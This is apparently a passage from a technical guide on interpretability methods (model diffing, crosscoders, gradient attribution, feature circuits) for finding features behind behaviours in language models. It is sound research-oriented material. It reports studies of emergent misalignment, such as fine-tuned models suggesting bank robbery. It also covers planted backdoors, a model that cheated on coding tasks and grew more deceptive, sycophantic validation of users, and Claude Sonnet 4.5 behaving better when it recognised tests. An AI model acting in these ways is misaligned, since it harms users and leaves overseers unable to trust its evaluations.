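Domain training requires a large body of relevant text, which may not exist for a rare behaviour such as deliberate deception. Text written by a model can fill the gap, but the new features may capture that model's style. It takes fewer resources to keep the general dictionary and train a small second one on its error term, so the new features concentrate on what the first dictionary left out. The investigator then has to label the new features and rank them on the same contrast set, with the same prompts held out.

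If none of this produces a usable feature, the difference between the two groups' mean raw activations still gives a direction for detecting or steering the behaviour. This direction can replace the missing feature in an experiment, but it explains less about what the model is doing because it has no label and may mix several concepts.

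## Comparing a model before and after training

The contrast sets in the previous section keep the model fixed and vary the text. If a behaviour appeared during training, an investigator can instead run the same text through the model from before and after that training, and rank features by how much their activity changed. Researchers call this model diffing. Because the text is identical, differences in topic or length cannot distort the comparison.

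Model diffing also narrows the search. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It typically takes far less computing power than pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) therefore expect the effects of fine-tuning to be limited in scope. Anthropic compares model diffing to the way an editor might use a change tracker to check only the new entries in an encyclopedia.

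### Features that grew during fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues used model diffing to study emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow fine-tuning to unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of incorrect answer made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

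They measured the behaviour on 44 prompts, using another copy of GPT-4o as a judge. It scored malicious intent to harm or control people and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. They trained their dictionary on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they hypothesised that the representations behind the behaviour form during pretraining. The search then had two steps.

Wang and colleagues first ran both versions on the 44 prompts and calculated the change in each feature's mean activation from the original model to the fine-tuned one. They averaged this change over nine misaligned models to rank the features, although they found that one such model was enough to find the most relevant ones. They kept the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had risen most.

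The second step was steering, which takes much more compute because the model must write new answers for every feature and the judge must grade them. Wang and colleagues first added each of the 1,000 features to the original GPT-4o at one fixed strength. They then adjusted the strength for each feature so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

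The strongest of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, ranked tenth by increase in activity. The other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, and six of the ten were outside the top 100. The ranking was useful for reducing millions of features to a thousand, but a researcher who read only the first few would have missed all ten.

The toxic persona feature fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also fired on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) in which the user tells the model to play a character. Several other features on the list were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters during pretraining, some of them bad. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen the bad characters, because they are more likely to give such advice, and the model would also pick up their other behaviour.

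The steering results are good evidence that these features influence misalignment, but less direct evidence that the characters existed before fine-tuning. A feature found by studying a misaligned model might only describe what fine-tuning produced. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It compares their effects with those of random sets of the same size and concludes that the persona directions are a pre-existing cause of the misalignment.

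Different features also produced different kinds of misalignment. Steering with the toxic persona feature made models recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Models fine-tuned on obviously incorrect advice showed more activity in the sarcasm features, and models fine-tuned on subtly incorrect advice showed more activity in a feature for understatement. Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how these patterns of activity relate to behaviour.

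Comparing a misaligned model with the original model also picks up changes unrelated to misalignment. For example, fine-tuning on health advice will change features for medical vocabulary whether the advice is good or bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compared the misaligned model with a reference model fine-tuned on benign data from the same domain, so that changes caused only by the domain cancel out. In each domain, the researchers took the 200 features that rose most as possible causes of misalignment, and the 200 that fell most as candidates for steering a misaligned model back. They prioritised features that appeared in the rankings for several domains. A reference model requires a second round of fine-tuning, but this is probably worthwhile for a small dataset.

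### Looking for a behaviour that nobody has noticed

The procedure so far requires prompts that bring out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested whether the first step would work without them, by measuring changes in feature activity on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. The researchers don't know how well the second step would work without such prompts, since steering tests need a behaviour to grade.

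The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect data. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score began to rise at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model's misalignment score on the 44 prompts was 0%, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

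These results are encouraging for monitoring, but the researchers already knew which feature to watch. Someone who did not know about emergent misalignment would have had to notice this feature among all the others that changed.

### Crosscoders

Wang and colleagues applied one dictionary, trained on pretraining data, to every version of the model. If fine-tuning creates a new concept, this dictionary may have no feature for it, which leaves the concept in the error term. Training a separate SAE for each version would cover new concepts, but the features would not match across dictionaries, so feature 500 in one could be unrelated to feature 500 in another. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with the original model's dictionary and fine-tune the dictionary itself, which lets them track how each feature changes. They describe the work as preliminary.

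A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models at once. It reads the activations of the two models on the same text and produces a single list of feature activations fᵢ. Each feature has two directions, one for each model. For a base model (one with only pretraining) and its chat version, the activations are

x_base = b_base + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,base + e_base

x_chat = b_chat + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,chat + e_chat

If a feature is useful only for rebuilding the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to length zero. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, therefore compared the two lengths:

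Nᵢ = ½ × (1 + (‖dᵢ,chat‖ − ‖dᵢ,base‖) / max(‖dᵢ,chat‖, ‖dᵢ,base‖))

Nᵢ is 1 when the base direction has length zero, 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 0 when the chat direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues label a feature "chat-only" if Nᵢ is at least 0.9 and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

They found that this measure can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. The sparsity penalty in the original crosscoder, which sums fᵢ (‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,chat‖) over all features, causes this by creating two artefacts.

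The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1, and an accurate reconstruction needs a direction of length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. If the penalty has a weight of 0.4, the best trade-off between error and penalty shortens each direction by 0.2, or to zero if it is shorter than 0.2. The chat direction then has length 0.8 and the base direction has length zero. The feature now looks exclusive to the chat model, and its contribution to the base model is left in the error term.

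The second artefact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with different features for the two models. A shared feature with length 1 in each model incurs a penalty of 2 when it fires with strength 1. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each of length 1 and firing with strength 1, incur the same total penalty, so training does not favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

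To detect both problems, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a chat-only feature's contribution, fᵢ dᵢ,chat, and finds the multiplier β that makes it fit the base model's activations best. It then does the same for the chat model's activations and calculates

νᵢ = βᵢ,base / βᵢ,chat

A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the error terms alone reveals complete shrinkage, and on the reconstructions alone, latent decoupling.

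Minder and colleagues applied the test to crosscoders for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder with the original penalty had 3,176 features classed as chat-only, but most were not specific to the chat model.

To fix this, Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a version of the TopK rule that keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of texts. BatchTopK does not directly penalise the lengths of the directions, so a weak base direction need not shrink to zero. It also discourages duplicates, because two features for one concept take up two of a limited number of places. The new crosscoder had fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed both tests. When they took the 3,176 features with the highest Nᵢ from each crosscoder, the BatchTopK set contained more genuinely chat-specific features at every threshold they tried. They saw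 similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models with further training for reasoning or medicine.

They also tested whether the chat-specific features mattered to the model's output. They added selected features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions still were from the real chat model's. The table shows how much of the original gap each set of BatchTopK features closed over nine tokens near the start of a response:

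| Features added to the base activations | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The half of the 3,176 with the higher Nᵢ | 50% |
| The half with the lower Nᵢ | 6% |
| All features in the crosscoder | 78% |

In the crosscoder with the original penalty, the half of the features with higher Nᵢ closed no more of the gap than the other half. Ranking the features by latent scaling did put the useful ones at the top, and using all of them closed almost exactly as much of the gap as BatchTopK did. BatchTopK therefore made the chat-specific features easier to find but didn't capture more of the difference between the models. Over full responses, each crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap, and the chat model's error term closed slightly more than the features did.

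Many of the BatchTopK features were easy to interpret. One fired when the user stated something false, another on questions about the model's own feelings, and several on different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the special tokens that mark the start and end of each turn in a conversation.

A crosscoder uses one value of fᵢ for both models, so it cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different text. This is a serious limitation for studying problems like emergent misalignment. If fine-tuning strengthens characters that the model learned in pretraining, the relevant features exist in both versions, and a search limited to features found only in the fine-tuned model could miss them.

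### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic applied this kind of comparison to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which reports the company's tests of the model, has a section on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

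According to a summary of the work in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model became increasingly aware of evaluations during post-training, the training stages after pretraining. SAE features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", also fired more often. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that these features were active when the model read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail.

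Anthropic's researchers then used steering to suppress the features. The model said much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Transformer reports that it was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests had grown stronger during training and influenced some of its behaviour, even when the model did not mention being tested.

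The increase in misbehaviour suggests that some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results depended on recognising the test. But a feature labelled "AI safety" may represent concern about harm as well as the suspicion that a scenario is artificial, so suppressing it could make the model less cautious directly. The change in behaviour alone does not distinguish between these explanations. The drop in comments about testing is more specific evidence that the features are related to evaluation awareness.

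The trend has continued with Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's assessment reports that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The company has so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

### Comparing neurons

Neurons make a before-and-after comparison simpler. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing network, so each neuron in the fine-tuned model has an obvious counterpart in the base model, and the comparison avoids the artefacts of crosscoder training. The vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream is a column of a weight matrix, so comparing it between versions doesn't require running either model.

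Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of several fine-tuned open-weight models, in which researchers had deliberately planted a behaviour, with its base version. Some models had backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a particular trigger appears. Others showed emergent misalignment or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind each behaviour and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They report that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining, which fits Wang and colleagues' account of emergent misalignment.

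Shone and Dunlap used the same comparison to study unlearning, which is training intended to remove knowledge from a model. They examined public models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models score lower on questions about the subject, but they could have either lost the facts or stopped producing them. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge, and unlearning that generalised seemed to work through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. A question-and-answer test would not reveal this, so unlearning is one of the more useful applications of comparing the internals of two versions of a model.

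### Limits of the comparison

Model diffing requires two closely related models, only one of which shows the behaviour. It therefore can't isolate behaviours that a model acquired in pretraining, unless the developer kept checkpoints from that stage. Outside researchers often have access only to the final version.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that a large change in a feature's activity may also be unrelated to the behaviour. They expect the problem to get worse with broader fine-tuning, which teaches a model many things at once. For example, turning a base model into a chat assistant changes how it handles refusals, personal questions and the format of a conversation. If the same training also makes the model flatter its users, the ranking will mix the features behind flattery with those behind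 all the other changes.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy because they already knew what the behaviour was, a judge could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that narrowly fine-tuned models carry conspicuous traces of their training objective in their activations, probably because of overfitting, and that mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning set largely removes them. Such traces may also make the deliberately altered models in Shone and Dunlap's study unusually easy to audit.

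Comparing checkpoints from several points in training can narrow down when a behaviour appeared, which reduces the number of unrelated changes. Another option is to rank features within a single model by their estimated effect on the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found more features that could steer the behaviour this way than by ranking features by their change in activity.

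## Estimating each feature's effect with gradients

An investigator who has only one version of a model can still rank its features by how much each contributes to the behaviour. The most direct way is to ablate each feature separately and measure the change in the behaviour metric, but dictionaries contain too many features for this to be practical. Attribution estimates these changes instead, which takes little more compute than running the model forwards and backwards once per completion.

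### The cost of ablating every feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically work with a dictionary of 2 million features. Each ablation requires another run of the model, so ablating every feature on 70 completions would require 140 million runs. At 100 runs a second, that would take more than 16 days for one behaviour.

Sparsity reduces the number of ablations somewhat. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that most SAE features are inactive on a given token, and that setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. With 64 active features per token, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o dictionary, a 200-token prompt still needs up to 12,800 ablations, which is a lot for one prompt. Skipping inactive features doesn't work for mean ablation, which sets a feature to its average value and so changes inactive features too. It doesn't work for neurons either, and Kramár and colleagues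 count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a single 1,024-token prompt.

### Deriving the estimate

Let L = −log p(C | prompt) be the model's loss on a completion C, so a lower loss means a more probable completion. Let aₜ be the activation at prompt token t in a middle layer, ā the average activation over a large set of prompts, and dᵢ the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The dot product aₜ · dᵢ measures how far the activation extends along the feature's direction.

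Mean ablation replaces aₜ · dᵢ with ā · dᵢ and leaves the rest of the activation alone. The resulting change in loss is

ΔLᵢₜ = L(with aₜ · dᵢ replaced by ā · dᵢ) − L(unchanged)

If this is large and positive, removing the feature makes the completion much less probable, so the feature was helping to produce it.

The estimate comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the change in a function by its slope times the size of the step. Let gₜ be the gradient of L with respect to aₜ, the vector that gives the slope of the loss for each number in the activation. The slope along the feature's direction is gₜ · dᵢ, and mean ablation moves the activation along that direction by (ā − aₜ) · dᵢ. Multiplying the two gives

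ΔLᵢₜ ≈ (gₜ · dᵢ) × ((ā − aₜ) · dᵢ) = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

The right-hand side is the feature's attribution at token t. It is the negative of the gradient along the direction, multiplied by the amount by which the activation along that direction exceeds its average.

This method saves computation because gₜ is the same for every feature. A forward pass through the model gives aₜ at every token, and a backward pass gives gₜ. Each feature then needs only two dot products per token, and matrix multiplication can compute these for the whole dictionary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing then average the result over the tokens of the prompt.

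This version ignores the SAE's encoder. Feature directions overlap, so aₜ · dᵢ can be well above average even when the encoder gives the feature an activation of zero. An investigator can instead use the SAE's own feature activations, fᵢ, and their averages, f̄ᵢ. Because the features and the error term eₜ add up to the activation, their attributions then add up too:

−gₜ · (aₜ − ā) = −Σᵢ (gₜ · dᵢ)(fᵢ − f̄ᵢ) − gₜ · (eₜ − ē)

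The last term estimates how much of the effect runs through the error term, which no ranking of features can capture.

### Comparing two completions

The invented numbers below show how attribution can rank two features differently from their activity or their gradients alone.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient along the direction, for the completion with the behaviour | −0.4 | −2.0 |
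| Activation above average | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Attribution for the completion with the behaviour | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attribution for the completion without the behaviour | 0.7 | 0 |
| Attribution difference | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Feature B has the steeper gradient, so a small push along its direction would make the completion much more probable. But B is barely active on this prompt, while A is strongly active, so A's attribution is four times as high. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend gradients for finding features that could steer a model towards a completion, and attribution for finding the features that led to it.

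A feature can have a high attribution without being specific to the behaviour. For example, a poetry feature can make both flattering and candid feedback on a poem more probable. Dupre la Tour and Mossing deal with this by sampling a second completion, C′, that comes from the same prompt but does not show the behaviour. They then subtract each feature's attribution for C′ from its attribution for C. In the table, A supports both completions almost equally, so its difference is only 0.1. B supports only C, so it keeps its full 0.2 and moves into first place.

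Both completions follow the same prompt, so the prompt's activations are identical and only the gradients differ. If g′ₜ is the gradient for C′, the attribution difference is

−((gₜ − g′ₜ) · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

For feature A, the two gradients are −0.4 and −0.35. The result estimates how much ablating the feature would reduce the log-probability difference, log p(C) − log p(C′).

As with other contrast sets, the completions should ideally come from the model being studied. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also average over many prompts and pairs of completions, which reduces the influence of any one wording.

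The choice of metric affects which features rank highly. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Goodfire wanted to show users which features lay behind each token that Llama 3 8B produced, but found log-probability confusing. The slope of log p(v) with respect to a rival token's logit z(u) is −p(u), so a feature can score highly by suppressing a likely rival, without promoting v at all. Goodfire instead used the logit of v minus the average logit of all tokens, which gives every rival the same tiny weight and cancels out features that raise all logits equally. Goodfire also found that summing a feature's attribution over token positions picked out useful features much more reliably than taking the maximum.

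Sometimes a feature matters because it suppresses the alternative to a behaviour. For example, a feature that makes candid answers less likely could be an important cause of flattery, and the log-probability difference between a flattering and a candid completion would include its effect.

### Tests on two misbehaving models

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two OpenAI models. One had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. The other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they chose prompts that sometimes produced good answers and sometimes bad ones, and sampled pairs with one of each. This gave 35 pairs for misalignment and 148 for undesirable validation. For each behaviour, they kept the 100 features with the largest attribution difference.

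Many of the features for misalignment were obviously related to it. The token closest to the top feature's direction was "outrage", and other high-ranking features pointed towards "murdering", "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "immoral".

The researchers checked the list by subtracting each feature from the misbehaving model and adding it to a separate, well-behaved one, then having GPT-5 grade the new answers. They repeated this test with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. For both behaviours, the attribution list contained more features that could increase or reduce the behaviour, and steering with its features changed the behaviour more on average.

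The comparison favours attribution, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of gradients. The attribution list came from comparing good and bad answers within one model, while the activity list came from comparing two models, so some of the improvement may come from the paired answers. Ranking features by their activity on those same answers would have been a closer comparison.

The same feature topped the attribution list for both behaviours. Adding it to the well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. The tokens it promotes include "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil", and it activates on long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary. Steering with it produces aggressive text that often contains violent or extreme language.

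One feature may therefore contribute to two behaviours that look quite different. However, strong steering towards extreme rhetoric could make almost any model endorse harmful acts or agree too forcefully with a user, so the steering results alone are weak evidence of why the original models misbehaved. The attribution results are stronger evidence because they come from answers the models gave without steering.

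### Why activity does not determine an intervention's effect

Activity-based rankings need no gradients, which makes them attractive for a first search. However, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, in general, records of activations and outputs cannot determine what an intervention will do.

Two prompts are enough to see why. Suppose an investigator records the activations x₁ and x₂ and the model's output F for each. Let v be a direction at right angles to x₁ − x₂, and imagine a second model whose output is

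Fₜ(x) = F(x) + t v · (x − x₁)

where t is any number. The added term is zero on both prompts, so both models produce exactly the same records. But steering along v by an amount ε changes the second model's output by an extra εt, which can be as large as one likes and either positive or negative. A correlation, a difference in means or a probe's weight depends only on the records, so none of them can determine even the direction of the effect.

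The argument applies whenever an intervention pushes the activation in a direction along which the recorded prompts do not vary. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, more than 99.9% of the typical steering push lay outside the directions covered by the prompts. This is partly because they analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, while activations in these models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

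Even when prompts vary in the relevant direction, a prediction based on activity can differ from attribution. To study this difference, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe that predicts the model's output from a feature's score, then used the probe's weight to predict the effect of an intervention. They showed that the difference between this prediction and the attribution splits exactly into three parts.

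Part of the difference between a probe's slope and a gradient comes from curvature. A probe fits a straight line across prompts, while a gradient gives the model's slope at a particular prompt. Suppose the activation is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the output is its cube. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

The gap also grows when a feature's activity correlates with something the intervention doesn't change. If two features always fire equally and only one affects the output, a probe that reads the other will still give it a large weight, even though changing that feature doesn't affect the output. A mismatch in token positions also widens the gap. For example, a probe that reads only the final token misses whatever an ablation changes earlier in the prompt.

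In ablations, the size of the change can also vary together with the model's sensitivity to it. Suppose a feature's activation x is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is x²/4. Ablation changes the activation by 0 or −2, and the output's slope is 0 or 1, respectively. Attribution multiplies the change by the slope for each prompt and averages the results, which gives −1. The probe multiplies its single slope of 0.5 by the average change of −1, which gives −0.5.

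In this last example, the probe is right. Ablation leaves the output at 0 on half the prompts and reduces it from 1 to 0 on the rest, an average change of −0.5. Attribution overestimates the change because the slope falls as the activation moves from 2 to 0. The three-part analysis explains why the two predictions disagree, but only real interventions can show which is more accurate.

### How well attribution predicts real interventions

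Guo and colleagues ran such interventions on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using eleven tasks such as naming capital cities and adding numbers. In one example, Gemma 2 9B is given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI, an importance score based on activity, ranked one feature first for this task, but ablating it raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. The gradients predicted both results closely.

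Among single-feature ablations that had some effect, the gradient-based method predicted the correct sign in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with only 17 to 35% for the probe. The probe read only the final token, so it predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there. Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong, so the low figures don't mean that the probe usually predicted the wrong direction. Fitting probes to scores averaged over all positions largely eliminated the predictions of no change, but the new predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16 to 54% of features.

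Attribution becomes less reliable as the intervention gets stronger. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the feature that attribution ranked first also had the largest measured steering effect per unit of intervention strength. Choosing at random would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28. In the table, standard deviation refers to the feature's own score, and maximum activation is the feature's highest value on the test prompts.

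| Strength of steering | Attribution correct | Probe weight correct | FDFI correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 × maximum activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 × maximum activation | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 × maximum activation | 5 | 3 | 2 |

At five times the maximum activation, attribution did little better than chance. For 65 to 74% of the features in this comparison, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size. At the maximum activation, the share was 4 to 24%.

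This matters because weak steering often leaves the model's answer unchanged. A push of one maximum activation changed the most likely first token of the answer in 5 to 22% of cases, and a push of five changed it in 30 to 68%. Changing what a model says may therefore require a push too strong for attribution to predict its effect. Attribution is still useful for choosing candidate features, but measuring the size of their effects requires real interventions.

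Guo and colleagues also selected sets of up to ten features on some prompts and ablated them on others. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations, by difference in means in 24, and by FDFI in 23, though the average advantage over FDFI was not statistically clear. The test favours attribution because the researchers picked its sets to maximise the estimated effect of ablation, but the results still support using attribution when the next step is to ablate the chosen features.

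### Refinements and their costs

The accuracy of the basic estimate depends on what the investigator changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested about 2,500 SAE features in each of two layers of GPT-2. It used attribution patching, which has the same formula but uses the activation from another prompt instead of the average activation. The estimates correlated with the results of real patching at 0.9996 or above. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) also found the estimates generally good for SAE features, though sometimes too low.

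Results for other parts of a model are less encouraging. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) estimated the importance of connections between components, but its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as the true effects. Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work better for small units such as neurons than for whole layers, because the effect of a small change is closer to linear. SAE features are also small units, but most of the evidence on them comes from small models and simple tasks.

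Several refinements address specific causes of error:

| Method | Problem it addresses | Additional cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | The slope changes between the original activation and the ablated one | About ten times as many passes |
| Second-order correction | The same problem | A backward pass for each feature corrected |
| AtP*, attention correction | Attention weights are close to 0 or 1, where their slope is nearly flat | Less than two forward passes |
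| AtP*, GradDrop | Positive and negative effects nearly cancel | A backward pass for each layer |
| Relevance propagation | Gradients become noisy in deep networks | Almost none |

Integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the baseline and the original activation. For a unit with activation a, baseline a′ and metric m, the estimate is

(a − a′) × (1/K) Σₖ ∂m/∂a, evaluated at a′ + (k/K)(a − a′) for k = 1 … K

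In the x²/4 example, when the activation is 2, ablation reduces the output by 1, but the basic estimate is 2. With K = 10, the average slope is 0.55 and the estimate is 1.1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also uses ten steps, with a baseline of zero. Marks and colleagues found that integrated gradients made their estimates for SAE features significantly more accurate.

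Keeping the computation to ten times the original requires moving all the features in a layer towards their baselines together, so the average slope for one feature also reflects changes in the others. Giving each unit its own path avoids this, but the computation grows quickly with the number of units. Zhang and Wang estimate that doing this for the attention heads of a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task, and a dictionary contains far more features than a model has heads.

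Zhang and Wang propose adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion instead. If s is the slope along a feature's direction, h the rate at which that slope changes, and c the activation above the baseline, ablation changes the metric by about

−sc + ½hc²

In the same example, s is 1, h is 0.5 and c is 2, so the estimate is −2 + 1 = −1, which is exact. The size of the second term relative to the first also indicates whether the basic estimate is reliable. In tests on Pythia-410M, a small open model, a ratio above 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, though most of the flagged estimates were not that far off.

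The correction does not always help. For one task on Pythia-410M, a single correction increased the average error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%, because the change in activation was too large. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the error to 18%. For SAE features in GPT-2, the correction reduced the average error by more than 80%, but the basic estimates were already so accurate that the ranking would hardly change. The correction is most useful for a shortlist of features, since each one needs its own calculation.

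Kramár and colleagues developed AtP* to catch important units that the basic estimate misses. An attention head compares queries with keys to determine how much weight each token gets. When one token already has nearly all the weight, a small change in a query or key has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though a larger change could shift the weight to another token. AtP* recalculates the attention weights with the changed query or key, and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. This correction applies to queries and keys, so it doesn't directly improve the estimate for a dictionary feature.

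GradDrop, the other part of AtP*, works with any unit. Suppose a feature raises the metric by 1.00 directly but lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Absolute values don't show whether a feature promotes or suppresses the behaviour, so the investigator also needs the basic estimate. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, and Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts. GradDrop is probably not worth the extra computation for a search that already uses dozens of completion pairs.

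*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses relevance propagation, which changes the backward pass by replacing the gradient with coefficients from rules that treat parts of the network as fixed. For example, some activation functions multiply their input by a factor that depends on that input, and one rule holds this factor constant. Similar rules fix the attention weights and the divisor that rescales activations between layers. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, this raised the estimates' correlation with real patching from 0.006 to 0.956. In a separate test on SAE features in the much smaller Pythia-70M, the features chosen with RelP accounted for the model's behaviour about as well as those chosen with integrated gradients.

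Because the rules hold attention weights constant, the estimates miss any effect that a feature has by changing which tokens the model attends to. An investigator who suspects that a behaviour depends on such effects should compare the results with those from ordinary gradients.

Any of these methods can still score a feature too high or too low. Real interventions on the shortlisted features will show which ones don't matter, but they won't identify an important feature that was left off the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues suggest a check for such omissions, which they tested on neurons and parts of attention heads. They intervene on random subsets of the units outside the shortlist and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given unit with that of the subsets that don't. Each run tests many units at once, and enough runs give a statistical upper limit on the largest effect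 of any unit outside the shortlist.

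## Tracing how features influence one another

A ranked list scores each feature's effect on a behaviour, but it doesn't show which features act through which others. Suppose a model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the list includes features for Dallas, Texas and capital cities. The model may have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The list could fit either account. The scores can also overlap. If the Dallas feature affects the answer only by activating the Texas feature, both scores include the same effect, and adding them counts it twice.

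Researchers tell these cases apart by building a graph in which the nodes are features and the edges are estimates of how strongly one feature directly affects another. One method, sparse feature circuits, uses ordinary SAEs and averages over many prompts. Another, circuit tracing, replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder and produces an attribution graph for a single prompt.

### Sparse feature circuits

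The method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* needs dictionaries for many places in a model, including the outputs of attention and MLPs and the residual stream after each layer. The investigator supplies pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric, here log p(are) − log p(is). At every place with a dictionary, the method rewrites the activation as a sum of features plus an error term. This leaves the model's output unchanged and makes each feature and error term a node whose effect on the metric the investigator can estimate.

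The method then uses integrated gradients to estimate how much the metric would change if a node took its value from the other prompt. It averages these estimates over the pairs and keeps the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value.

The remaining nodes need edges. For an earlier node u and a later node d, the edge weight estimates how much of u's effect on the metric m passes directly through d:

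weight(u → d) ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u′ − u)

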